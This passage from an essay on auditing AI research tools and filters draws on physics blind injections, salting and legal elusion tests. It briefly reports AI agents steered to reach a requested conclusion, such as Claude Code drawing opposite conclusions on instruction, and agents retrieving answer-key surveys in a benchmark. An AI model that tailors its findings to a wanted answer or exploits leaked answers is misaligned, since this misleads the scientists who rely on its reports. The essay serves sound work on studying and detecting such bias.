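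Gottweis and colleagues also report that ratings of Co-Scientist's outputs rise the longer it works, but Co-Scientist produces those ratings itself. When experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research problems, Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. The average across all four systems is always 2.5, so with only 11 problems, this result barely separates Co-Scientist from the others.

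Wider tests of AI judges are discouraging. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), no model's ratings of hypotheses correlated above 0.35 with human experts' ratings on any quality, so they explained about 12% of the variation at best. AI judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, a preference that the experts' ratings didn't support. This is a concern for a tournament in which a language model judges ideas written by language models.

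*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas about language processing, some from people and some from an AI agent. Reviewers scored the AI's ideas higher before the work, but the AI's scores fell so much more afterwards that the human ideas scored higher. Human reviewers made the first judgements, so people as well as machines have difficulty telling a good idea from a good description.

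*HindSight* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with research that scientists later did. Ideas that an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to match later research (a correlation of −0.29), while ideas rated as more feasible were somewhat more likely to match (0.25). This measure scores a good idea poorly if nobody has taken it up, so the negative correlation for novelty may partly reflect what scientists like to work on.

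Part of the problem may be how people ask models to judge hypotheses. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) tested whether models could pick out the hypothesis that experts had pursued. A score calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to words did better than asking the model directly. Models may therefore hold information about hypotheses that a tournament based on their stated judgements doesn't use.

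None of these studies measures how many good ideas were ranked too low to be tested. Scientists can learn from the failed experiment when a highly ranked drug doesn't work, but a drug that Co-Scientist ranks 400th leaves no result, so nobody can tell whether the ranking was right. Wrongly rejected drugs could easily outnumber the successes. Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidates and shows scientists 30, of which 55%, or about 16, would work. If only 2% of the other 970 would work, the system has discarded about 19 good drugs.

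Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on freely available papers and has little access to negative results. It may therefore keep proposing ideas that have already failed in unpublished work.

### Setting agents to refute claims

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that scientists use agents first of all to try to refute claims. They argue that AI speeds up programming because code that fails to run or pass its tests can be discarded. An agent that reanalyses a fixed dataset has no such check. Each new analysis adds another plausible explanation, and only new experiments can rule explanations out.

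Until those experiments exist, Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's findings as hypotheses. They also want every claim from existing data to come with the best available attempt to refute it, for instance by testing whether some other difference between the groups explains the result. Researchers have always known they should do this, but it took time they could spend writing the next paper. An agent can now produce both the analysis and the attempted refutation with almost no time or money. Journals could ask for data and code that run, and reviewers could use their own agents to check them.

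POPPER, a system from 2025, already does some of this. It derives a series of tests from a hypothesis and combines their results using e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no real effect. If that limit holds for each e-value regardless of earlier results, their product also averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. This is true even if the agent looks at the results to decide when to stop, which avoids the 64% false alarm rate that comes with running 20 tests. According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER matched doctoral-level bioinformaticians at checking hypotheses in a fraction of the time. However, it works only on existing databases, and its protection against chance findings doesn't extend to errors caused by misleading data.

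An agent told to refute a claim can search for failures as selectively as it could search for successes. Suppose an effect is real and each specification has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the agent tries 20 independent specifications, the chance that at least one misses the effect is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, so the agent would nearly always find a result to report against the claim.

In a demonstration, Fa and Culjak asked one AI agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in American survey data, and another to find none. The first reported that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for each extra 10 units of vitamin D in the blood, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.068 to −0.023. The second reported a change of +0.005, which it called no association. But its interval ran from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The two results don't contradict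 each other, because the second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one the first reported.

A refutation should count only if, before anyone saw the result, there was good reason to expect the test to expose a false claim. Fa and Culjak's targeted checks would mostly meet this standard, but an indiscriminate search for null results would not. The proposal also doesn't address discarded hypotheses. Co-Scientist's reviewing agent already looks for assumptions that would invalidate an idea if they were wrong, and a harsher critic would reject more good ideas as well as more bad ones.

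### Publishing the whole range

Because AI analysts can run many analyses with little effort, another remedy is to run the alternatives and publish all of them. Miao and colleagues did this for the immigration question, pooling the specifications of pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents and keeping the 4,392 that passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect and the rest a positive one. The range containing the middle 95% of estimates was about 2.8 times as wide as the confidence interval of a typical single analysis, so a reader who saw only one such analysis would have seen well under half of the uncertainty.

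They then defined an m-value to measure how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that somebody could have run. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the pool, then

*m* = 2 × the smaller of P(*T* ≤ *t*) and P(*T* ≥ *t*)

An m-value compares a result with those from other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with those expected from the same analysis of new data under the null hypothesis. One human team had reported a negative effect more than 12 standard errors from zero, but its m-value was 0.03, meaning that only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were as strongly negative. Of all the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the agents' pool. The pool cost about $100 to produce.

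An analysis with a low m-value can still be right. The best specification may be rare, perhaps because it uses a method that most analysts find tedious, and a common specification can contain a mistake that everybody makes. The 71% also doesn't mean that the effect is probably negative, since that figure depends on which analyses the agents tend to run. About a fifth of the human specifications used kinds of model that the agents never tried. A pool built with a different model, GPT-5.4, agreed with the original on 93% of the extreme cases, which is reassuring, but two language models can share the same tendencies. Whoever builds the pool could also bias it through their choice of the agents' beliefs, so the procedure for building it has to be public and preferably fixed in advance.

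Two analyses can honestly report similar ranges of estimates and still reach opposite conclusions. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code's estimates would have looked much the same with or without the instruction to find support, but its written conclusions would still have been opposite. Scientists who publish the range also need to publish the rule they use to draw a conclusion from it.

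For data analysis, publishing every specification is a stronger remedy than refutation, because it shows readers the ones a selective analyst would have left out, whichever result the analyst favoured. The two also work well together, since a targeted check is more convincing when readers can see how the claim holds up under other specifications. Google could publish Co-Scientist's entire ranking of hypotheses for almost nothing, including those that failed the first quick review, but they would be untested. Google DeepMind acknowledges that AI has made ideas abundant while refutation remains slow and costly, because cells take time to grow. Finding out how many good drugs the tournament dropped would take experiments on low-ranked candidates, each costing as much as an experiment on a high-ranked one.

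## Checking a random sample of what was rejected

Testing a drug that Co-Scientist ranked 400th is expensive, but reading an abstract that a literature search rejected takes a minute or two. An auditor can estimate how many good papers a filter lost by reading a random sample of the rejects. Particle physicists have to take the sample in advance, by recording some collisions regardless of whether the trigger menu selects them.

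### Recording collisions at random

*The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (2024) describes how ATLAS improves on CMS's random trigger when collecting zero-bias data. When Level-1 registers an electron or photon candidate above 15 GeV, ATLAS waits about 89 microseconds, the time protons take to make one full turn of the ring, and records what happens next. The same two bunches are crossing again, but the new collisions are unrelated to the ones that set off the trigger. Denser bunches set off the trigger more often, so the sample represents each pair of bunches in proportion to the collisions it produces, which a purely random trigger would not do. ATLAS keeps about 10 of these events a second.

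Physicists can run any trigger algorithm on zero-bias events and count what it would have rejected. *Detecting and Adapting to Distribution Shift in Real-Time Anomaly Triggers* (Agrawal, 2026) proposes doing this continuously for anomaly triggers such as AXOL1TL and CICADA to readjust their thresholds as the beam weakens.

Zero-bias events mainly contain detector noise and soft background collisions, according to *Jet energy scale and resolution in the CMS experiment in pp collisions* (2016). Because most of these events are uninteresting, ATLAS also takes "enhanced-bias" data, the energetic mixture it used to train GELATO. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) describes a special menu that runs for about an hour and records around a million events. The menu has a known prescale for every condition and includes a random component, so physicists can calculate a single weight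 for each event that undoes the prescales and restores the mixture of a zero-bias sample.

### Weighting by the inverse of the pass probability

The weight is one divided by the pass probability. If a trigger keeps one in 1,000 events of some kind, each kept event stands for itself and 999 others:

estimated total = sum over the kept items of 1 / (pass probability)

This works because an item with a pass probability of 0.001 adds 1,000 to the sum one time in 1,000 and nothing otherwise, so it adds exactly one on average. In the earlier example, where the assistant returned 15 studies for a claim and 10 against, weights of 1/0.3 and 1/0.2 would restore both counts to 50.

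Weighting removes the bias but adds noise. If a trigger with a prescale of 1,000 keeps 12 events, the estimated total is 12,000, with a standard error of about 3,500. Keeping one more event by chance would raise the estimate by 1,000.

Every item also needs some chance of being kept, because weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance. Prefiring violated this condition even for zero-bias data.

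### Weighting what a research agent reads

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, applied inverse weighting to deep research agents. What an agent reads first affects what it searches for next and when it stops, so the documents it opens are not a fair sample of those available. An audit starts from a candidate pool, a fixed set of *N* documents. Each document has a score *Y* from −1 (evidence entirely on one side) to +1 (entirely on the other), and the target is the average over the whole pool:

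target = (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

The method, called CESS, uses a simple model to predict every document's score before the search begins. It then corrects the average prediction, *m̄*, with the documents that the agent opened:

estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) × sum of (*Y* − *m*) / (*N* × *p* × *s*)

The sum runs over the search rounds that took place, up to a maximum of *K*. For each round, *m* is the predicted score of the opened document, *p* is the recorded probability that the agent would pick that document, and *s* is the probability that the search would reach that round. Dividing by *p* corrects for selective reading, and dividing by *s* corrects for selective stopping.

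Suppose a pool of 10 documents has an average predicted score of 0.1, and an agent opens only one of them. The model predicted 0.4 for that document, but its actual score is 0.8. If the agent had a 20% chance of picking it, the correction is 0.4/(10 × 0.2) = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the chance was only 5%, the correction is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.9.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average, even with poor predictions, if the logged probabilities are correct and every document has some chance of being picked. But the estimate from one short search can be far off, as the example shows, so CESS pulls it part of the way back towards *m̄*. In the main experiment, CESS kept about 55% of the correction.

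That experiment used 200 questions from MS2, a benchmark built from medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies in total. Two language models each searched for four rounds on every question, with the studies in three different orders (original, supporting first and opposing first), for a total of 1,200 runs. The team also tested a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 debatable claims in 216 runs, and based its estimates on the first two documents picked. In the table, "error" is the average distance from the target, and "order effect" is how much the estimate changed when opposing studies came first instead of supporting ones.

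| Method | Error, medical questions | Order effect, medical questions | Error, public agent | Order effect, public agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Weighting, not pulled back | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with averaging the documents read, CESS cut the error by 9.2% and the order effect by 39.4% on the medical questions. With the public agent, it cut the error by 60.1% and the order effect by 87.2%.

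The inverse weights account for only part of the improvement. On the medical questions, weighting alone did worse than the plain average. With the public agent, most of the improvement came from the predictions, which were nearly as accurate as CESS without using anything the agent had read. In another test, with searches of up to ten rounds, a crude alternative had an error of 0.243, against 0.310 for CESS, although the order of the documents affected it more. This alternative moved the agent's average three-quarters of the way towards the typical answer to other questions. The weights do remove the bias they are meant to remove, and in a large simulation they cut the order effect from 0.748 to 0.001. But with two or four documents per search, noise is often a bigger problem than bias.

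### Documents the agent could never reach

If the agent has no chance of reaching some share ρ (rho) of the pool, CESS reports an interval instead of a single number. The unreachable documents could all score −1 or all score +1, so if the reachable ones average *r*, the target lies between

(1 − ρ)*r* − ρ and (1 − ρ)*r* + ρ

The interval is 2ρ wide on a scale from −1 to +1. With *r* = 0.3 and a fifth of the pool out of reach, it runs from 0.04 to 0.44, so the evidence still leans towards the claim. With three-tenths out of reach, it runs from −0.09 to 0.51, and the auditor can't tell which way the evidence leans.

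An agent that always opens the top-ranked document has zero probability of opening any other. When Xiao and colleagues simulated a search with no randomness in its choices, it could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The intervals contained the right answer in all 16,000 cases, but their average width must have been about 1.93, out of a possible 2.

An agent's designers therefore have to leave some of its choices to chance, and log the probabilities, before anyone can audit it this way. For the public agent, Xiao and colleagues replaced the search tool with one that selected documents at random from a fixed pool, giving each at least about a 1% chance of selection. Most people who use a commercial agent on the open web have neither a fixed pool nor logged probabilities. Even with both, CESS estimates an average over the pool alone, and that average will be biased if whoever assembled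 the pool left out most of the opposing studies.

Correcting a conclusion also doesn't measure how far the search policy steered it. If one search ranks supporting studies first and another ranks opposing studies first, a good correction brings both to the same answer, so the difference between the corrected answers is close to zero however differently the two agents read. To measure steering, Xiao and colleagues replaced the agent's choice of documents with random choice, its stopping decision with a fixed ten rounds, or both, in 4,800 runs, and compared the uncorrected averages. The effect of the agent's choices was moderately repeatable from run to run. The differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with that effect, with rank correlations of 0.24 and 0.27 for the two models.

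### Elusion tests in legal review

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over its relevant emails and files, usually after search terms or software have selected them from a huge collection. Lawyers can check what was rejected with an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that turns out to be relevant is called the elusion rate. The test doesn't require logged probabilities, because the discarded documents can still be opened.

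The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about a neck-worn fan in which the parties disputed whether the plaintiff had produced all its relevant emails. The court-appointed special master worked with them on an order requiring the plaintiff to redo part of the production and run an elusion test. The test sampled both documents that matched no search term and documents that people had read and judged irrelevant, so it could expose human errors as well as bad search terms. But the party that had discarded the documents also reviewed the sample. An audit of an AI screen has the same weakness if the model that rejected the papers also judges the sample, since it will probably repeat its mistakes.

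Zabaleta and Lin in effect ran an elusion test when they reread 500 of the papers their models had rejected and found two that were relevant. That elusion rate of 0.4% was tolerable because the review had found more than 1,800 relevant papers. Had it found only 50, the same rate among the same 36,816 rejects would have meant a recall of about 25%. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, point out more generally that recall depends on the number of relevant papers left behind, not on their share of the rejects.

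Legal practice has often blurred this distinction. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. In a discard pile of a million documents, 2 percentage points is 20,000 documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes people who sell and promote these methods for quoting such margins in a way that suggests they apply to recall.

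### How many rejects an auditor has to read

Suppose a screen keeps 90 relevant papers and rejects 9,600 papers. An auditor reads 300 of the rejects, chosen at random, and finds none relevant. If 94 relevant papers were among the rejects, a sample of 300 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the screen may have missed up to about 94 relevant papers, so its recall could be as low as 90/184, or 49%.

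In general, if an auditor reads *n* of *R* rejects, the chance that *m* missed papers all escape is roughly

(1 − *n*/*R*)^*m*

To show a recall of at least 95%, the auditor must rule out five or more missed papers, because recall is 90/94 (just above 95%) with four missed and 90/95 (just below) with five. Setting the formula to 0.05 with *m* = 5 gives a sample of about 4,300, or 45% of the rejects.

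| Rejects read, none relevant | Missed papers still possible | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 94 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 77% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 88% |
| 4,327 | 4 | 96% |

Those 4,327 papers must also all be irrelevant for the auditor to certify 95% recall. A screen that missed two relevant papers would have 98% recall, but it would fail this audit about 70% of the time, because the sample would include at least one of them.

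Cleverer methods can't greatly reduce the number of rejects an auditor must read. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that checking the kept papers, however thoroughly, puts no useful limit on what a filter missed, because the kept papers would look the same even if every reject were relevant. They also prove that the number of rejects an auditor must read grows in proportion to *R*/*m*, even if the auditor chooses each paper based on the previous ones. Until the auditor opens a missed paper, a pile that contains a few looks the same as a pile that contains none. For the screen above, the auditor must read at least about 1,700 rejects on average if a perfect screen is to have a 95% chance of passing. Reading fewer would require an assumption about where the missed papers are, and the result would then depend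 on that assumption.

The guarantee holds only if the auditor can reliably recognise a relevant paper and the filter was final before the audit began. If a team finds two missed papers, rewrites the AI's prompt to catch them and rechecks the same sample, a clean result will prove very little. The team needs a fresh sample to test the new prompt.

Sampling requires far fewer checks when relevant items are common. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through an example in which a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences and rejects the other 70,000. The auditor again reads 300 rejects and finds nothing relevant, so the filter may have missed up to 853 relevant sentences. A second sample, of 500 flagged sentences, shows that the filter caught at least 4,983 relevant ones, so its recall is at least 85%. For the screen with 90 relevant papers, finding nothing relevant in 300 rejects could guarantee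 a recall of only 49%.

### Deciding when to stop reading

Many systematic reviewers use software that puts the abstracts most likely to be relevant first and updates the order as they read. They decide when to stop, and in doing so reject every abstract they haven't reached. A popular rule is to stop after a set number of irrelevant abstracts in a row. When Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested this rule with 50 in a row, reviewers would have missed more than 5% of the relevant abstracts in 39% of cases.

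Their alternative applies the logic of the elusion test. The reviewer samples the unread abstracts at random and stops when, if recall were still below the target, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding so few relevant ones. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of this test with 14 other stopping methods on 81 sets of abstracts that people had already screened in full. The test was the only method that never stopped before reaching its recall target. Rules that stop after a run of irrelevant abstracts found only about a third of the relevant papers on average. One of the paper's authors had helped invent the test, but the code and simulation results are public.

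The safety required extra reading. With a target of 95%, reviewers would have read on average about a third of the abstracts that remained after they had reached the target, because they could not know they had reached it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded records that no person read. The reviewers did not state their stopping criteria in 57 of them, and only seven reviews discussed the bias or other limitations that this exclusion might introduce.

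Some researchers now want to drop recall targets altogether. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) points out that recall counts every study equally, although a few large, good studies often determine the answer. It proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) chooses when to stop based on the expected value of that decision to the person making it, including the cost of further screening. Either approach could save a lot of unnecessary reading. But if the software puts similar studies first, an estimate can stabilize early, and reviewers may stop before they reach the studies that disagree.

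### Rare evidence

Random sampling is weakest when a few rejects matter a great deal. Suppose a single report of a dangerous side effect would change the conclusion. In the screen with 9,600 rejects, the auditor would have to read 9,120 of them, or 95%, to have a 95% chance of finding one missed paper.

One of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's data sets has only 47 relevant papers out of 5,999. When reviewers had found 45 of them, 5,029 abstracts remained unread. To confirm a recall of 95%, they would have had to rule out that three or more of those were relevant. By the formula above, that takes a random sample of about 3,200 abstracts with no relevant papers in it. At the corresponding point in another data set, with 240 relevant papers out of 4,108, reviewers would have had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369 unread abstracts, and a sample of about 700 would be enough. Repke and colleagues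 left out data sets with extremely few relevant papers, so their results don't show how much reading the safest rule would require for them.

Physicists face the same problem on a larger scale, since a small random sample rarely contains the rare events they are looking for. If ATLAS recorded 10 randomly chosen ("zero-bias") events a second, it would catch a Higgs boson about once every 35 days of continuous running. *A Bottom Line for the LHC Data by Leveraging Pileup* (2016) suggests a way to get a much larger random sample without recording any more events. When a trigger keeps a crossing of proton bunches because of one collision, it also keeps the other collisions in that crossing, which it did not select. After the collider's planned upgrade, these extra collisions would be equivalent to a random sample of one in every 4,000 to 6,000 collisions. They would do better than the ordinary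 triggers only for processes that those triggers accept less than about 0.03% of the time.

An auditor can find missed papers faster by checking the most likely candidates. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes 209 records that all four screening workflows had rejected. A later run with GPT-5.4 picked out 13 of them, and rereading showed that two of the 13 deserved a full-text review. A random sample of 13 would probably have contained fewer. But the 13 were not chosen at random, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how many records that deserve a full-text review remain among the other 196.

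An auditor could borrow the approach behind ATLAS's enhanced-bias data and sample heavily from the rejects most likely to be mistakes and lightly from the rest, with known probabilities. If a second model marked 200 of the 9,600 rejects as borderline, the auditor could read half of those and 2% of the rest. That comes to 288 papers, slightly fewer than the original 300. Each relevant paper found would count as two if it came from the borderline group and as 50 if it came from the rest. This would work well if the second model were good at spotting the first one's mistakes. A relevant paper that both models rated plainly irrelevant would still have only a 2% chance of being read, and finding one would raise the estimate by 50. For evidence this rare, planting known examples and counting how many the filter keeps is usually more informative than random sampling.

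## Planting known signals to test a filter

Physicists test their searches by planting fake signals in the data, often without telling the people who analyse it. Several hundred physicists spent six months working on one of these fake signals.

### The Big Dog

LIGO is a pair of detectors, in Washington state and Louisiana, built to find gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that spread out from events such as black hole mergers. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one directly. LIGO was running jointly with Virgo, a detector near Pisa, and the analysts had agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add fake signals, called blind injections, to the data.

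*LIGO-Virgo "firedrills"* (Katsavounidis, 2021) describes the rules for planting fake signals. Three or four people chose the fakes, and they were free to choose none. They made the detectors respond as if a gravitational wave had passed, so the test covered the hardware as well as the software. They recorded what they had done in an "envelope" that was to stay closed until the searches were complete. The analysts had to write a finished paper about anything they found, and would submit it unchanged if the envelope was empty.

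A strong signal arrived on 16 September 2010, and LIGO reports that scientists saw it within about a minute. Its frequency rose, as expected for a signal from two black holes or neutron stars spiralling into each other. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. Within hours, the Swift space telescope and five ground-based telescopes were searching that part of the sky for an afterglow, but they found nothing.

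Everyone knew the Big Dog might be fake but agreed to treat it as real. At first they could say only that noise had much less than a 1% chance of producing it. After careful analysis, they estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. Other teams looked for a fault that could have affected detectors thousands of kilometres apart at the same moment, and the only plausible explanation they found was a blind injection. An independent committee checked all the work. The members then voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce the first detection of gravitational waves.

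On 14 March 2011, the LIGO and Virgo collaborations opened an envelope revealing that the "Big Dog", an apparent gravitational-wave signal, had been planted as a test. About 300 people were in the room in Arcadia, California, and another 100 watched by video.

### What the fake exposed

The analysts found the signal, but some of their programs missed it. In *Blind Injection Studies in LVC*, Hayama (端山, 2011) describes two of these programs. One looked for matching patterns in the two LIGO detectors, which required an estimate of the background noise. A burst of noise in the Louisiana detector nine seconds before the signal spoiled that estimate and hid the signal. The other program, Omega, selected the noise burst instead of the signal. When Omega was given the signal's exact time, the signal was obvious. Tests on clean data would probably not have revealed this weakness, because Omega could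 recognise the signal when nothing else was nearby.

The programs that found the Big Dog gave very different estimates of how often noise would produce a similar signal. A search for short bursts of any shape estimated once every 3.3 years, which was too often to meet its threshold of once every eight years. The figure of 7,000 years came from a search that compared the data with predicted shapes for merging stars and black holes. An equally strong signal of a shape nobody had predicted might therefore not have counted as a detection.

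The fake signal also contained mistakes. According to the envelope, the source was a neutron star and a black hole, not two black holes, and it was far from Canis Major. Within hours, the collaboration traced both differences to bugs in old injection software. The software used an outdated model of the signal and reversed the signal's sign in one detector, which shifted its apparent position in the sky. Once the analysts allowed for the bugs, they recovered the right values. An auditor who finds a mismatch between the planted signal and the recovered one should therefore check the planted signal as well as the filter.

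Hayama also reports a second fake, which imitated a pulsar and lasted about 20 days. The organisers revealed it before the analysis was complete. The standard searches could not have detected such a short signal unless they assumed a different observation length, but a follow-up search in a narrow frequency band did find it.

Katsavounidis says the exercises were very helpful but took up a lot of people's time and delayed publications. Analysts may also be less keen to search if whatever they find could be a fake. He suggests planting fakes only during a short period fixed in advance and revealing them quickly, even if the results are less thorough.

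### Salting a search for dark matter

Dark matter experiments usually plant fake signals in their data throughout a run, a practice physicists call salting. Analysts can examine every event, but they don't know which ones are fake until they have finalized their method.

LUX, the predecessor of LZ, used 250 kilograms of liquid xenon. A particle that hits the xenon makes a flash of light, then a second flash when the electrons it knocked loose reach the gas above the liquid. *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib, Alsum et al., 2016) describes how LUX began salting its data with fake signals in December 2014. The team took real flashes from calibration data that the analysts couldn't see and combined them into pairs that looked like a WIMP hitting a nucleus. It chose four numbers at random, within loose limits, to set the number of fakes and their energies.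 Someone outside the collaboration kept the list of fakes until the analysts had settled their selection rules and statistical models.

After LUX removed the salt, the analysts found two kinds of bad event in the remaining data. In one, a single light sensor had caught about 80% of the first flash. In the other, the light seemed to come from the gas instead of the liquid. Neither could be a WIMP in the liquid, so the team added two rules to exclude them. They tuned the rules on calibration data, and each keeps more than 99% of good events. Adding the rules was reasonable, but it changed the selection after the team had seen the real data, which salting is supposed to prevent.

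*Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (Baxter, Bloch and colleagues, 2021) gives as one advantage of salting that analysts can see every event, so they can discover rare backgrounds before the analysis ends. LUX analysts didn't discover these two kinds of background that early, possibly because an analyst who sees a strange WIMP-like event can assume it is salt and move on.

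CDMSlite, an experiment with a germanium crystal in a Minnesota mine, used far more salt. In *Search for low-mass dark matter with CDMSlite using a profile likelihood fit*, Agnese, Aralis and colleagues (2018) explain that the detector's noise varied over time, so analysts needed to see all the events to remove it. The team therefore replaced a random number of real events, between 280 and 840, with fake ones. The analysts learned only at the end that the number was 393.

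Replacing events was simpler than adding them, because the data format numbered events in sequence. Replacing them also discouraged analysts from fitting their rules too closely to the events they could see, since they knew that real events they had not seen would be restored later. To make each fake, the team added standard pulse shapes to a sample of real noise and scaled them to match a real calibration event. An experienced colleague, who took no further part in the analysis, then inspected the results for anything that would reveal which events were fake. Whenever the colleague found a problem, the team fixed it and started the process again.

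After the analysts applied all their selection rules, 105 fake events remained alongside 401 real ones. The team had aimed for the number of surviving fake events to be one to three times the size of the smallest signal it expected to be able to rule out. That many fake events could disguise a real signal of about that size.

### Measuring a filter and keeping analysts unsure

Salting can measure the probability that a filter passes a signal, and it can keep analysts from knowing the true result. These purposes require different amounts of salt.

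In CDMSlite, 105 of the 393 fakes survived, a pass probability of 27% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. This estimate is fairly precise, but it averages over the energies of the fakes, and real dark matter might have a different mix of energies. LZ uses far fewer fakes. Haselschwardt (2024), in *New Dark Matter Search Results from the LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) Experiment*, reports that seven of eight passed every selection rule, consistent with the expected efficiency. With only eight fakes, though, the result is also consistent with a pass probability as low as 53%, at 95% confidence.

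A later LZ search provided even less evidence. Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues (2025), in *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering*, planned for zero to three fakes to survive. Only one was in the relevant energy range and part of the detector, and it passed. One pass in one trial excludes only pass probabilities below 5%.

LZ can do this because it measures its efficiency separately, with many thousands of calibration events. It adds salt to keep analysts unsure which events are real. Only 19 events survived in the later search, so analysts who didn't know whether two or three of them were fake would have found it hard to steer the analysis towards a preferred answer. Salting guards against what Haselschwardt calls the "human tendency to want to see patterns in data" (quoted in Berkeley Lab, 2024).

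Another dark matter experiment, TESSERACT, used salt only for measurement, so the fake signals didn't need to be secret. *First Limits on Light Dark Matter Interactions* (2025) describes adding pulses of known energy to the raw data at random times and comparing the spectrum of measured energies before and after. The team repeated this at energies from 0.361 to 30 electronvolts to calculate how often the experiment would catch very faint events, including those that reach the trigger threshold only because noise pushes them up.

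### Known particles as a test

Physicists don't need to make fake signals if the data already contain a known one. For example, CMS has tested its anomaly detectors on particles discovered decades ago.

In one test, the CMS Collaboration plotted the combined mass of muon pairs in events that AXOL1TL, one of the Level-1 anomaly triggers, had kept. The plot had clear peaks from two known particles, the J/psi and the Z boson. The Z stood out more strongly than it does in zero-bias data, probably because it is rarer and heavier than the J/psi. However, CMS scaled the AXOL1TL and zero-bias distributions to the same total area, so the plot shows which masses are relatively more common in the events AXOL1TL keeps, but not what share of Z bosons it keeps.

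CMS used stored data to test a different kind of anomaly detector on the top quark. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes the detector as a classifier trained, without labels for individual jets, to tell apart two mixed samples of jets, one of which probably contains more unusual jets than the other. If the samples differ mainly in how much of some signal they contain, the classifier can separate them only by learning to recognise that signal.

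The jets the classifier selected had a clear peak in mass near 175 GeV, where top quarks should appear, and the jets it rejected did not. Physicists then looked at which measurements had most influenced the classifier and worked out from them that the unusual jets had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a b quark and split into three prongs, which is a good description of a top quark. The test therefore covered interpreting an anomaly as well as detecting it. It was still easier than a real search, because the physicists knew what was there and looked in a range of masses that included it.

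CMS also planted simulated signals of different strengths in simulated data and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the training. For both two-prong and three-prong jets, all the anomaly methods were more sensitive than a search that ignored jet structure, but less sensitive than a search designed for the particular signal. A conventional rule for selecting two-prong jets helped with two-prong signals but was markedly worse than no rule for three-prong signals, a failure that tests on two-prong signals alone would have missed.

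### What 20 planted items can show

If a filter keeps each planted item with probability *p*, and the items pass or fail independently, it keeps all *n* of them with probability *p*ⁿ. When every item has passed, the lowest pass probability that is still credible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this equal to 0.05:

lowest *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

An auditor who plants 20 relevant papers and gets all 20 back can conclude that the pass probability is at least 86%. If the filter rejects one of the 20, the lower bound drops to 78%.

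| Items planted, all kept | Lowest credible pass probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

This takes much less work than reading rejects, since 300 irrelevant rejects could guarantee a recall of only 49% in the earlier example.

But the 86% applies only to papers like the planted ones. Suppose nine-tenths of the relevant papers on a topic use its standard vocabulary, and a screen keeps 95% of those. The remaining tenth come from another discipline with its own terms, and the screen keeps only 20% of them. If all 20 planted papers use the standard vocabulary, they have a 36% chance of all passing, and the auditor will learn nothing about how the screen treats papers from the other discipline. It would be better to plant some of each kind and report the results separately.

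Checking whether a filter favours one side of a question takes many more items. An auditor would need to plant nearly 300 studies on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between pass probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 at the 5% significance level. Matched pairs should require fewer studies. The auditor could write two versions of an abstract that differ only in the direction of the result and see which the assistant keeps.

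### Planting items for an AI assistant

The simplest items to plant in a literature search are real papers. A scientist who already knows 20 relevant papers can leave them out of the prompt and count how many the assistant finds. Zhang and colleagues did this on a large scale with the papers cited in expert surveys.

Famous papers are easy to find, so an assistant will probably do better on them than on the rest of the literature. Papers the scientist found by searching a few journals or a trial registry by hand would give a fairer test. The assistant may also find a list of the answers. Zhang and colleagues' agents sometimes retrieved the survey that served as the answer key.

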